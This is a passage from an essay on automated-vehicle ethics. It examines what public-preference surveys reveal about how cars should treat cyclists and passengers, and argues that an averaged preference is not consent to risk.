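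The finding that the social dilemma disappears is also based on what people said they would accept, and nobody in the German survey faced any real danger or loss. Krügel and Uhl recommend a better test for future research, which would give participants money and take some away whenever "their" car crashed. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* cites the German survey as evidence that human drivers put themselves at risk to help others, but the survey only supports the weaker claim that people say an automated car should do so.

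Surveys can also identify features that designers have neglected. Krügel and Uhl, with Bryn Balcombe, asked 1,138 Americans about a car that would stop after a collision, call the police and record what had happened. Participants rated a manoeuvre as more moral when the car would do these things afterwards, even though every crash in the study was fatal regardless. They were also willing to pay for the technology. Most of them thought automated cars could already do all this, although the cars often couldn't. The study shows that people cared about what a car does after a collision well before a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

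If the criticism is that cars don't understand people, surveys mainly help by supplying missing information. Designers can learn from them that the public wants a car to take the severity of harm into account, or to stop after hitting someone. Surveys don't help a car interpret a particular cyclist's movements, and a planner that follows the average answer has no more concern for that cyclist than one that follows an engineer's guess.

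### A preference is not consent

Krügel and Uhl see a moral role for surveys as well. According to contract theories of ethics, imposing a risk on people is justified only if they have agreed that it is acceptable. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a planner trained on the judgements of a representative sample could put a kind of collective agreement into practice. People would make those judgements before knowing which situation they would face, so their interests at that moment wouldn't distort their answers. An automated car would also follow the agreed principle in situations where a human driver in a hurry might not.

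An average of people's preferences is a better basis for a planner's values than one engineer's opinion, but it doesn't show that people agree. If 60% of people would leave a cyclist 1 metre and 40% insist on 1.5 metres, the average is 1.2 metres. The 40% have not agreed to that gap, and if they include most cyclists, most of the people at risk have rejected it.

The German sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 by age, sex and region. It included no children and nobody over 69, although both groups walk and cycle and older people are more easily injured. About 93% of participants had a driving licence and 78% drove at least twice a week. Expert surveys can also consist mostly of licence holders. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) surveyed 90 experts, of whom 86 had a licence and 35 were involved in developing automated vehicles. Many drivers also cycle,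 so these figures don't prove that anyone ignored cyclists' interests. But if a population has far fewer cyclists than drivers, a sample that represents it will too.

Researchers could survey more cyclists, or report cyclists' answers separately, to show whether the people most exposed to the risk accept the same trade-offs as everyone else. But the cyclists would still be answering a question about a hypothetical car. A cyclist who says in a survey that a 1-metre gap is acceptable hasn't given a company permission to pass her that closely on the road.

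Passengers are in a different position because they can refuse to get in. If a taxi company told them that its cars accept slightly more risk to the people inside to protect those outside, boarding would be a form of consent. The surveys suggest that many people would agree to this. A cyclist doesn't have that choice, because she can avoid the company's cars only by staying off the road.

Requiring every cyclist's consent would be unworkable, since a single objection could stop all traffic, and human drivers don't ask for it either. A public authority could instead hear from the people who bear the risk, set a limit on the risk to each person and publish its reasons. It could then lower the limit when those people show that it is too high. Survey results would be useful evidence for setting the limit, especially if they covered how much delay people would accept to give a cyclist more room.
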